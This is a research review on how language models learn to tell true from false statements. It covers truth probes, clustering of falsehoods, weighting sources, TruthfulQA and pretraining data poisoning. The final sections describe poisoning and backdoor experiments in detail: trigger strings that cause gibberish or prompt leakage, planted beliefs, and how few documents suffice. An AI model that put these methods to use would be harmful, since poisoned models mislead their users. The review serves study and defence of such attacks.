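Llama-3-8B, an open model that Meta trained on ordinary text, behaves partly as the hypothesis predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues had it complete sentences about the languages people speak, after other sentences of the same type. The correct answer was 4.55 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Part of this gap may come from the true sentences, which could have made the correct answer more probable than it would have been with no context. The test also used a single type of fact, so the model may have learned from the context only that this list of languages was unreliable.

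A linear probe on Llama's activations separated true from false sentences with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers. To test whether the model uses this information, Ravfogel and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for true and false sentences, multiplied it by three and added it to the activations in layer 11. The correct answer then tended to become more probable, even after false sentences. This fits the claim that a truth direction makes the model less likely to give correct answers in a false context. Adding a random vector of the same length would show how much of the effect is specific to truth.

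Neither test shows how Llama acquired its truth direction. To study how such a direction forms, Ravfogel and colleagues used Pythia-6.9B, an older open model for which its developer, EleutherAI, published copies saved at many points in training. They gave each copy series of four statements, with the first three either all true or all false, and measured its predictions for the fourth.

| Training step | Correct answer ranked first | Extra uncertainty after false context (entropy) | Probe AUC |
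|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.42 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The probe's AUC clearly rose overall, although it was noisy, starting at 0.38 before any training and dipping from 0.84 to 0.78 late in training. Memorization improved fastest early on, while the effect of false context continued to grow after recall had nearly levelled off. But knowledge of the facts and the truth signal developed together, without a long interval in which the model had only the knowledge. This may be because a real corpus keeps introducing new facts while the model is already learning to use the old ones.

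A newer model shows a similarly gradual improvement. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the error of a truth probe on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3 fell from 0.286 after 10,000 steps to 0.151 at the end of the first stage of pretraining and 0.105 after the second. On the 32-billion-parameter version, the error fell from 0.177 after 15,000 steps to 0.072 in the released base model. These errors indicate how strong the truth signal is, but many causes besides clustered falsehood could have strengthened it.

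The details of the toy mechanism do not carry over to Pythia. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation there; it builds up gradually over many layers. This is not surprising, because feed-forward blocks, which the one-layer model lacks, are also nonlinear and could detect a mismatch without normalization. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) finds that these blocks write against the truth direction in small language models, and that a single direction captures less of the available truth signal as the share of facts a model cannot produce grows. The second result would be expected if models judge a statement by comparing it with a stored fact, but it does not show that clustering taught them to do so.

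### Do false statements cluster in real text?

Part of the hypothesis is that false statements cluster in real documents, and the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the mechanism. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), a dataset that labels the events mentioned in documents. They kept the 71,274 mentions with labels that expressed certainty, of which 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered independently, both mentions would be "certain-false" in 0.044% of pairs from the same document, but the observed rate was 0.09%, about twice as high. A chi-square test on 2,913 documents gave a value of 4,174, far too large to attribute to chance.

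However, Li and colleagues apply the label to an event that the text presents as "certain not to happen or have happened", not to a false claim. They told annotators to ignore outside knowledge and look for cues in the text such as "prevent" and "can not". In one of their examples, a driver was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" gets the label because it did not happen, but the sentence may be true. If an article reported a battle that never took place, the annotators would label the battle as certain to have happened.

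The twofold excess therefore shows that mentions of things that did not happen tend to occur together. Subject matter could explain this, since an article about a cancelled expedition will mention many such events. Some of the excess may also come from the annotation rules. When an event is labeled as not having happened, one rule gives the same label to the events that the dataset lists as its preconditions, which are usually in the same document.

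The documents are also a problem. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles, but MAVEN-FACT builds on *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020), which took all 4,480 from Wikipedia. Even if the labels marked actual falsehood, an encyclopedia would be a poor place to find the contrast between reliable and unreliable sources that the hypothesis needs.

Gemini found an average of 0.35 factual errors per document in ClimbMix, which allows a rough check of whether real false claims cluster. If errors were spread across documents at random, about 70% of documents (e^(−0.35)) would have none. The actual figure was 72%, so there is little sign of clustering. But this check could easily miss it. Gemini may have listed only the most obvious errors in a bad document, and it probably missed many of the widely repeated falsehoods that a conspiracy site would contain. Nvidia had also selected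 the documents for quality, so many of the least reliable sites may have been absent.

Falsehoods plausibly cluster on the open web, but how strongly they cluster also matters. Ravfogel and colleagues trained only on perfect correlation in both the artificial corpus and the CounterFact sentences, so one false statement guaranteed that the other came from the same unreliable source. They did not test partial correlation or independent errors.

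The entropy calculation suggests that partial correlation would provide a much weaker incentive. If the MAVEN-FACT rates described false claims, knowing whether one statement was false would save only about 0.0003 bits in predicting whether another was, compared with 0.15 bits under perfect correlation at the same false share. Even with stronger clustering, where 1% of statements are false and a false statement raises the chance that the next one is false from 1% to 10%, the saving is about 0.002 bits. That is one-fortieth of the saving in the main experiment and a fifth of the smallest saving that produced a truth direction, which occurred at ρ = 0.999.

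These figures cover one pair of statements. A long document contains many statements, and a model that combined them could become much more certain about the source than it could from one. Style and other marks of authorship, which the artificial corpus excludes by design, would add to that evidence.

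## Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones

A long document may contain many clues to its author's reliability, but the training data doesn't label authors as reliable or unreliable. Statisticians and database researchers have studied the same problem, which they call truth discovery, by trying to work out what is true from conflicting reports without knowing how reliable each source is. Their methods show what a model could learn about reliability from unlabeled text, and where such learning has to fail.

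### Counting and weighing conflicting reports

The simplest method is to accept the majority's answer. In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out when this helps. Suppose five sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are, which has a probability of

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

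If 101 independent sources are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. But if each source is right only 40% of the time, the majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding more sources lowers that further.

Sources' independence matters as much as their accuracy. If four of the five sources copied the fifth, all five are right or wrong together, so the majority is right only as often as the fifth source is, 60% of the time.

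A majority vote also counts a careless source as heavily as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate the right answers and the sources' error rates together, using the example of clinicians who disagree about the same patients. In a simplified form, the method has four steps:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally true.
2. Estimate each source's accuracy, p, from how often it agrees with those answers.
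3. Work out the answers again, giving each source a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The weight is the logarithm of the odds that the source is right. A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five independent weaker sources have a total weight of 2.03, so the single good source narrowly outweighs them. If it says yes and the other five say no, the probability of yes is 54%. If a sixth weak source also said no, the more likely answer would be no.

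These methods are useful in practice because even commercial data can conflict. In *Truth Finding on the Deep Web*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2015) compared websites that publish stock prices and flight times, two subjects on which they expected clean data. They found many inconsistencies, and some sites had quite low accuracy.

### Why agreement is not enough

The method uses only how often the sources agree, without any correct answers, and very different sources can agree at the same rates. Suppose three independent sources answer yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. The first two agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of cases. The first and third agree in 66% of cases, and the second and third in 62%. If the sources were instead right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, all three rates of agreement would be the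 same as before.

No amount of data can distinguish these two situations. Dawid and Skene's method arrives at the first because it starts from the majority answer, which amounts to assuming that sources are right more often than wrong. Probes that are trained to find a consistent true/false division of statements in a model's internals have the same ambiguity, since swapping "true" and "false" leaves the division just as consistent.

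The ambiguity depends on wrong sources agreeing with each other. On a yes-or-no question they always do, because there is only one wrong answer. If there are a hundred possible wrong answers and sources choose among them at random, the bad sources rarely agree, so frequent agreement is good evidence of truth. But when most of the sources on a subject repeat the same false story, the method will rate them as reliable and give lower ratings to the sources that contradict them.

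Copying can produce the same failure without a majority of bad sources. Suppose three websites are independent and right 80% of the time, while five others all copy a single source that is right 60% of the time. The five copies always win the vote, so the method rates them as nearly perfect and estimates the independent sites' accuracy at 56%, which is how often they agree with the copied text. The final answers are right 60% of the time, whereas a vote among the three independent sites would have been right 90% of the time.

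Shared mistakes are the best evidence of copying. Suppose two sources are each wrong 10% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over 100 possible wrong answers to each question. If they are independent, they give the same wrong answer to about one question in 10,000. If one copies the other, they do so on one question in ten. Shared correct answers reveal much less, because both sources would be right 81% of the time if they were independent and 90% of the time if one copied the other. Popular misconceptions weaken this test, since two writers can pick up the same one without having read each other.

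### Groups of truthful agents

Training might lead a language model to do something similar to Dawid and Skene's procedure. If some sources are consistently accurate, recognizing them helps the model predict what they will write next. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) call the sources "agents" and propose that a model groups agents with similar habits into "personas". No agent is right about everything, so under their hypothesis a model can learn a general distinction between true and false only if agents who are truthful about different subjects have something else in common, such as a formal style or agreement on certain facts.

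They tested this on artificial arithmetic. Each line of the corpus contained an agent's name and an equation by that agent. Every operator had a true meaning and a false one, so an agent might use a symbol for addition correctly or treat it as subtraction. Two agents used the true meaning 80–100% of the time for every operator, and two others did so 0–20% of the time. About half of the equations were therefore false, and the false ones followed consistent rules and came mostly from the second pair. In a comparison corpus, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable in general.

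Joshi and colleagues trained small four-layer transformers on both corpora. They fitted a linear probe to predict, from the activations at the equals sign, whether the model was about to give the true answer. They trained the probe on half of the operators and tested it on the other half. For every number of operators they tried, the probe did better when the corpus contained generally truthful agents. Without those agents, its performance varied widely from run to run.

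The contrasting corpus may differ from the main one in the amount of falsehood as well as its structure. If its four agents are truthful about strictly separate sets of operators, at most one of them is truthful about any given operator. With the same rates of truthfulness as before, at least 70% of its equations would then be false on average, compared with about 50% in the main corpus.

Another experiment tested whether a model would extend an agent's record to a new operator, using some agents that appeared with only three of the four operators. When the corpus contained truthful and untruthful groups, the model predicted that an agent who had been truthful about three operators would be truthful about the fourth, and that an untruthful agent would remain untruthful. This pattern disappeared when the other agents were each truthful about only some operators. In that case, the model predicted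 that even the most truthful of the new agents would use the false meaning of the fourth operator, apparently because the most similar agent in the training data did so.

In this experiment, probes on the model's last layer recovered the true answer to an unfamiliar combination of agent and operator at least 92% of the time, even for untruthful agents, and the false answer at least 79% of the time, even for truthful ones. Probes for the answers to unrelated operations scored below 48%. The model seems to have computed both the true and false answers and used the agent's name to choose between them, as it might if it represented the true and false rules as separate methods.

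Telling reliable sources from unreliable ones is much easier when every equation has a name in front of it than it is in ordinary web text. The models that Ravfogel and colleagues trained formed a truth direction without any such cue, but the errors in their training data were random. Joshi and colleagues found a usable signal when the errors were coherent and the local false share was about 50%. At that same share, Krestnikov's models showed no preference between the true rule and the false one when nothing indicated who had written each solution.

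### Learning more from sources with a good record

A model might also learn more from a new document if its source has been right before. Krasheninnikov et al. (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this by giving famous people meaningless aliases. One training line might state that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra, while separate question-and-answer lines state that xyz was a queen. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which served as the name of its source. Definitions from one source always matched the questions and answers, while those from the other never did.

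After training the 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on this material, they trained it further on definitions of new aliases, with no questions attached. All the new definitions were correct for the final test, whichever source they carried, but the model still answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition came from the source with the good record. The difference was small but consistent over 20 repetitions with different random strings.

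Krasheninnikov and colleagues also tested sources that each gave a mix of true and false definitions. When both sources were right half of the time, the source made no difference to what the model absorbed. The source mattered more as the difference in accuracy grew. When one source was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the model absorbed the good source's occasional false definitions more than the bad source's occasional true ones. Dawid and Skene's weights have the same effect, because they favor a trusted source even when it is wrong.

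The effect became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. It weakened as the batch size grew and effectively vanished when each training step used the whole dataset, though the model's general performance also fell. It appeared only if the definition ended with the person's name. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the source with the good record. This result is still unexplained and is hard to describe as trust in a proven source.

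*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains the main result as inference, in which the model concludes that a source is reliable because this would explain the earlier data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues favour a more mechanical account. They found that the parameter updates from a definition and from questions about it pointed in more similar directions when the definition came from the reliable source, even for aliases the model had not yet trained on. Learning such a definition therefore also improved the model's answers. Linear probes could not identify from the model's activations which source had defined an alias, so the model probably was not looking up the source when it answered.

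"Reliable" here means consistent with the rest of the training data. If the answers to the questions had been false, the same process would have taught the model to learn more from the source that matched them.

### Newspapers over novels

Real documents are rarely labelled as reliable or unreliable, but a model may use their style as a cue. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of facts, including a birthplace, a university and an employer. Five biographies of each person gave one set of facts in one style, and five gave the other set in another style. After training the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on all ten, they checked which set it assigned the higher probability. Because both sets appeared equally often, a model unaffected by style would assign the higher probability to each style's version in half of the comparisons.

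| Favoured style | Compared with | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report | Novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper | Social media | 60.7% |
| Correct spelling | Poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Scientific report | Social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper | Scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media | Novel | 50.2% |

The preference for newspapers over novels remained when the test sentences were written like a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. Larger Pythia models had a stronger preference for newspapers over social media, and two Chinese models shared this preference.

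The facts were invented, so neither version was true. Formal text may also just be easier to learn from. When Li and colleagues trained the model on one style at a time, without conflicting facts, it learned faster from newspaper and scientific prose. Misspelled biographies contain unusual tokens, which could slow learning regardless of credibility.

Li and colleagues then tried to change the preference by changing how often other biographies supported each style. For one group of people, they added biographies in a neutral style that supported either the newspaper or the novel version. They added nothing for a second group, so the conflicting versions remained equally common. When the neutral biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, the model no longer preferred the newspaper version for people in the second group. When nine out of ten supported the novels, the model came to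 prefer the novel version.

What the model learned about some people therefore affected which style it followed about others. This is the best evidence in the experiment that consistency with other text causes the preference. It also shows that the preference was weak, because fine-tuning on a few hundred invented lives removed it even though it came from pretraining on trillions of tokens.

Li and colleagues also created a preference among invented newspapers. They began each biography with "According to" and a newspaper's name, and gave one set of newspapers more support than another. The model learned to favour the better-supported set, and could do so even when the only difference was whether the same newspaper's volume number was above or below 1,000.

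### When repetition outweighs the source

Every disputed fact in the style experiment had equal support on both sides, so the results don't show how many informal passages it would take to outweigh a newspaper. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, measured something close to this, although they put the conflicting information in the prompt rather than in the training data. They gave 13 open models two tables of facts about invented people, places and products, attributed each table to an invented source, and asked about a detail on which the tables disagreed.

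Most models ranked government agencies above newspapers, and newspapers above private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that the credibility models assign to eight real news brands correlates with ratings from the site Media Bias/Fact Check, with some mismatches.

Schuster and colleagues then set one government table against two social media posts:

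| Support for the social media version | Average shift in probability |
|---|---|
| Two tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two tables from the same account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names two accounts | 6.2 points |

Two tables were enough to make every model favour the social media version. By Condorcet's reasoning, a second independent account should count as new evidence, but a repeated post should not. Yet repeating one account's table shifted the models' preferences nearly as much as adding another account, while naming a second account without repeating the table hardly shifted them. Telling Qwen models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning the smallest Gemma model to give the same answer with and without repetition, combined with a prompt about credibility, removed 79% of the effect.

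A model may treat copies differently in pretraining than in a prompt. But frequency matching predicts the same behaviour in both cases, because log loss counts every copy of a sentence in full. Developers commonly remove duplicate documents before training. This discards exact copies but can leave a rumour that many sites have reworded.

Models also have trouble using a source's stated reliability. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave versions of Gemma and Qwen four-option multiple-choice questions with a tip from a predictor whose accuracy, p, was stated. The correct weight for the tip is ln[3p/(1 − p)], which is zero at an accuracy of 25%. At 0%, the tip rules out the option it suggests. Both models moved substantially towards the suggested option at 25%, and also at 0%.

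*The SMeL Test* (2025) gives models documents of varying trustworthiness. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Reuters report was more trustworthy than a conflicting document from an unknown source, then answered that it did not know. Models that reason before answering were better than others at separating good sources from bad ones. Schuster and colleagues did not let their models reason, so those models may be better at discounting repetition than their results showed.

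### Giving the source during pretraining

Web corpora usually record where each page came from, but developers have traditionally left this out of the training text. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training. They omitted the domain names for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten standard tests. A model trained the ordinary way scored 55.7% with the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

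The domain name also affected the answers when Gao and colleagues put it in front of a question:

| Site named before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 48.4% | 43.2% |
| 4chan, an anonymous message board | 53.6% | 47.8% | 41.1% |
| Fact Monster, a trivia site | 60.9% | 52.4% | 45.7% |

The model had learned to associate the trivia site with correct answers, or at least with text that resembles a quiz, but it had not learned to give very bad answers under 4chan's name. These tests mostly cover common sense and school science, so they don't show how the model would handle a fact on which the two sites disagree.

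Training sped up even without recognizable site names. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. Labels that described a page's topic worked almost as well, at 56.6%. The benefit apparently came from marking which documents belonged together. They suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful groups, or may simply organize what it learns better without distinguishing groups by quality.

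Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, provide some evidence for the first possibility. Seven-eighths of their training tokens came from junk biographies, which described a vast number of invented people and were of no use for the test. This greatly reduced how much the model memorized from the useful biographies, unless each useful biography began with a special marker. The model had to learn the marker's value during training, without any explanation. However, the junk biographies did not contradict the useful ones, so the model learned which biographies were worth memorizing rather than which were true.

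Later work has narrowed down which labels help. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), web addresses and detailed quality scores each let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match a baseline trained on 100 billion, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that the benefit of addresses does not come from the topics or formats they indicate, but did not explain the mechanism. It also warns that models trained with such labels are easier to steer towards untruthful text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a released model trained on documents that began with their content type, language, domain and source.

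A source label could make coherent errors less harmful by making the contradictions between sources predictable. A model can learn that one site gives one answer and another site gives a different one. But the labels don't show which site is right, and if someone asks the question without naming a source, frequency matching still applies.

### Common misconceptions

Popular misconceptions are coherent errors that occur naturally, without an experimenter planting them. TruthfulQA, introduced in 2021, is a set of questions about these misconceptions, including the supposed influence of blood type on personality. TruthfulQA calls the resulting mistakes "imitative falsehoods" because a model makes them by reproducing what people write.

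Early results suggested that the problem would get worse with scale. Larger models such as GPT-3 gave more false answers than smaller ones because they were better at reproducing the errors in their training data. But *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reported that by January 2025 the most capable models tended to score highest, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably close to human performance. Scores also seemed to improve with size among base models.

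In 2023, Joshi and colleagues used TruthfulQA to look for personas in Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model. Alpaca answered 39% of 164 test questions truthfully. Fine-tuning on true answers to other TruthfulQA questions raised this to 74%, and fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. The training questions were factually unrelated to the test questions, so they concluded that fine-tuning had switched the model between a truthful persona and an untruthful one. Training on ordinary trivia questions did not help, so the improvement did not come from general practice at answering questions.

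Alpaca may simply have learned to answer "no" more often. Joshi and colleagues note that many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another collection, human judges rated 54% of the original model's answers truthful and 59% after truthful fine-tuning, a change well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers did carry over to these questions, reducing the figure to 31%.

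Similar clues affect the multiple-choice versions that many developers use. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could reach 79.6% on the original version without seeing the questions. One weakness is that several wrong options may be paraphrases of each other, which makes the right one stand out. TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one right and one wrong answer. They found that nearly all models did better on it than on the original, which suggests those models had not relied much on the extra options. But *judging by the cover* reports that six surface features, such as an answer's length and number of negations, still help separate true answers from false ones in the new version.

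Recent results vary mainly with the strength of the model. In *TriEval* (2026), two older small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, correctly answered 40% and 63% of a sample of 30 TruthfulQA questions, and had the most trouble with widely repeated cultural myths. In *ConflictScore* (2026), the open model gpt-oss-20b scored 85.03 when it revised its answers using retrieved documents. Asking a model to judge the documents' trustworthiness first raised the score only to 85.19.

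Larger models also do well on specialist misconceptions. *MRI-Eval* (2026) includes ten questions based on misconceptions about magnetic resonance imaging. Claude Opus 4.6 answered all ten correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered nine, and Llama 3.3 70B answered eight. The four models that made mistakes all missed the same question. They may have learned the same misconception from shared training text, or the question may be badly written.

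Strong models' results on TruthfulQA don't show that they can pick out the truth when most of their training text is wrong, because nobody has measured how much of the text about these misconceptions is false. Famous myths attract fact-checks, encyclopedia entries and lists of common errors, so most of the text about them may well give the true answer. TruthfulQA has also been public since 2021, and its questions and answers have probably entered many corpora.

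Training after pretraining also accounts for some of the improvement. On TruthfulQA, base models scored substantially below chat models with similar results on general tests. A developer can teach a model to give the scientific answer rather than a familiar myth, even if the myth is more common in the corpus. Such training probably helps less with obscure falsehoods that developers have never noticed.

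## Models pretrained with a small share of planted falsehood

Researchers can measure how much harm a falsehood does in pretraining by planting a known amount of it in the corpus. Most who have done this study data poisoning, in which an attacker adds text to the corpus to change how the model behaves. The planted text changed what the models wrote, even though it usually made up less than 1% of the corpus and in one case only 0.00016%. Image classifiers, by contrast, can learn even when 89% of their labels are wrong.

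### Medical misinformation in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) first counted how often medical concepts appeared in each of the 22 datasets that make up The Pile, an open corpus. Most matches came from two collections of biomedical research, PubMed Central and PubMed Abstracts, but a significant number came from Common Crawl web pages. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest.

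Alber and colleagues then asked whether ordinary users could add misinformation to each dataset if someone collected it again today. They classified seven datasets as vulnerable: Common Crawl, a second web crawl, GitHub, Hacker News, Stack Exchange and two subtitle collections. They classified the other 15 as stable.

These labels describe how a source is moderated, not how accurate it is. Project Gutenberg counts as stable because nobody can alter a book published before 1919, though the book's medical information may be a century out of date. Wikipedia also counts as stable, even though Semnani and colleagues found that about 3.3% of its facts contradict other information in Wikipedia. The audit therefore shows where someone could add false medical claims, but not how many The Pile already contains.

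Alber and colleagues trained language models from scratch after replacing some of the training text with false medical articles. These articles made up 0.5% or 1% of the 31.4 billion training tokens for six models with 1.3 billion parameters, and a seventh model was trained on clean text. For models with 4 billion parameters, the false articles made up as little as 0.001% of 104.7 billion tokens. Reviewers then read hundreds of the models' continuations of short prompts, such as the name of a condition followed by "treatment" or "risks".

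The poisoned models were more likely to write harmful text. The smallest share of planted falsehood that produced a statistically significant increase was 0.001%, in a 4-billion-parameter model. That is about a million tokens, or 1,750 articles of average length.

The poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on standard benchmarks. The tests included medical exam questions, but one of these exams covers more than 2,000 topics, so few questions were probably about the poisoned subjects. Models this small may also have known too little medicine to lose many points. A broad benchmark score, like the overall share of falsehood in a corpus, is an average over thousands of subjects and can hide serious problems in a few.

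Alber and colleagues tried three remedies. They told the model trained with a 0.001% false share to follow the best medical evidence, and they gave it relevant PubMed abstracts to read before it answered. They also fine-tuned a model trained with a 0.1% false share on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these remedies significantly reduced the harmful output. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot that has been.

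A more successful remedy was to check the output against a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 relationships between medical terms. GPT-4 broke each passage into simple claims, for example that a drug may treat a disease. A smaller model matched the terms to their nearest equivalents in the graph, and the check rejected any claim whose relationship was not in the graph.

The check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful, which gives an F1 score of 85.7%. Together with the overall accuracy of 78.1%, these figures imply that about 71% of the test passages were harmful. Flagging every passage would therefore have given an F1 score of about 83%, which is nearly as high. The figures also imply that the check flagged more than half of the harmless passages. In ordinary use, where harmful passages are rare, most of its warnings would be false alarms.

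### Beliefs planted at a share of 0.1%

Before releasing a pretrained model, developers fine-tune it on example conversations and then train it to prefer better answers to worse ones. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of planted text survive this post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 0.1% of the tokens came from planted conversations that served one of four goals. Three of the goals used a backdoor, meaning the model was meant to misbehave only when a particular string, called a trigger, appeared in the prompt.

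| Goal | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Answer with gibberish | Yes | Gibberish in up to 100% of answers |
| Context extraction | Repeat the text of the prompt | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handcrafted attack |
| Jailbreaking | Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in unsafe answers |
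| Belief manipulation | Favour one product over another, or get a factual comparison wrong | No | Consistent shift towards the planted answer |

Of the four attacks, belief manipulation most resembles ordinary misinformation. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of products and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Nile is longer than the Yangtze. For each, they wrote 40 questions for training and 10 others for testing. They counted the attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than the alternative. Poisoned models of every size favoured the planted answers more often than clean models did.

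One 7-billion-parameter model denied that Texas is larger than California and gave areas of 121,500 and 126,500 square miles to support its answer. Texas is about 60% larger. The corpus must have contained many pages with the correct area of each state, but far fewer that compared the two directly. The planted conversations did make that comparison, so they could have made up a large share of the text that answers this question.

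The amount of planted text was also large. A share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens. If these were divided equally among the 100 comparisons, each had about a million, as much as all the misinformation in the 0.001% medical corpus.

Zhang and colleagues tested shares below 0.1% only for denial of service. That attack survived post-training at 0.001%, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%, but neither figure applies to beliefs. The required share can depend heavily on the behaviour. Models poisoned for jailbreaking, for example, failed to comply coherently with harmful requests even before safety training, apparently because 0.1% was too little text for them to learn how.

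### The same number of documents in a larger corpus

All of these models trained on the same amount of text, so a lower share always meant fewer planted tokens, and the experiment could not show whether the share or the number mattered. Souly and colleagues tested the two separately by planting 100, 250 or 500 documents in corpora of widely different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

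Each planted document contained a trigger followed by random tokens. To detect the backdoor, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text that a model wrote with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a value of 50 corresponds to a choice among 50 equally likely tokens. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 planted documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

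They found the same pattern when they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They continued pretraining the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from its halfway point, with poisoned shares between 0.1% and 5%. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on so far. Packing many of them into the same batch made each one less effective, possibly because fewer separate updates then included poisoned text. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

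Souly and colleagues did not determine whether more complex behaviours need more documents. Anthropic, an AI developer that took part in the research, also limits the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes effects.

### Why planted text needs so small a share

The image classifiers tolerated so many wrong labels because the errors were random and evenly spread. But planted errors are consistent with each other and concentrated on a few subjects, much as Kearns and Li's adversary concentrated false labels on rare cases.

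A trigger takes this concentration to its limit. No other document contains it, so gibberish follows it every time, however large the corpus is. A false fact usually has to compete with true passages, and their number grows with the corpus. Suppose a corpus contains one true passage about a fact for every 240 million tokens, and someone adds 250 passages that all give the same false answer. The two corpora below are the size of the ones that Souly and colleagues used for their smallest and largest models:

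| | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of trigger occurrences followed by gibberish | 100% | 100% |
| True passages about the fact | 50 | 1,083 |
| False passages about the fact | 250 | 250 |
| Local false share for the fact | 83% | 19% |

A model that matched these frequencies would usually give the false answer after training on the smaller corpus and the true one after training on the larger. The number of false passages would have to grow from 250 to about 5,400 to keep the local false share at 83%, whereas the backdoor needs no such increase.

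However, the local share alone does not explain the backdoor results. When Souly and colleagues planted only 100 documents, gibberish still followed the trigger every time it appeared in the training data, but the models did not learn the behaviour. A model needs a minimum number of examples to learn something at all, and if other text contradicts those examples, they also have to be numerous relative to that text.

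The medical results fit this account. About 1,750 false articles could outnumber all the other documents in a corpus that discuss a rarely mentioned drug, but would hardly change the balance of true and false text about depression.

Alber and colleagues also used a test that can detect a falsehood well before it becomes the majority answer. The medical models drew each token at random from their probabilities, after an adjustment that made likely tokens somewhat more likely, whereas the image classifiers gave only their top guess. If a false continuation had a probability of 20% and the only alternative was true, the false one would still appear about 12% of the time after this adjustment. Reviewers who read hundreds of passages can notice such an increase, even if the model's most likely answer is still correct.

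### How models acquire and forget facts

Whether a fixed number of passages can teach a false fact depends partly on how long a model retains each one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured this with passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters and inserted each passage ten times, once every 100 training steps. After each step, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to the key words of the invented fact.

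The probability jumped after each exposure and then declined until the next one. Because the model lost only part of each gain, the gains added up. The decline was fast at first and then slowed, roughly according to

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a × log(t₂/t₁)

Here R(t) is the fraction of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, and a is the rate of forgetting. The model therefore loses as much of the gain between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. It forgot identical copies faster than paraphrases, and forgot faster when trained with small batches.

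Under this formula, the whole gain eventually disappears. Chang and colleagues infer that a model can learn a fact only if the gap between exposures stays within some limit. If the gap is longer, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and more training at the same rate will not help.

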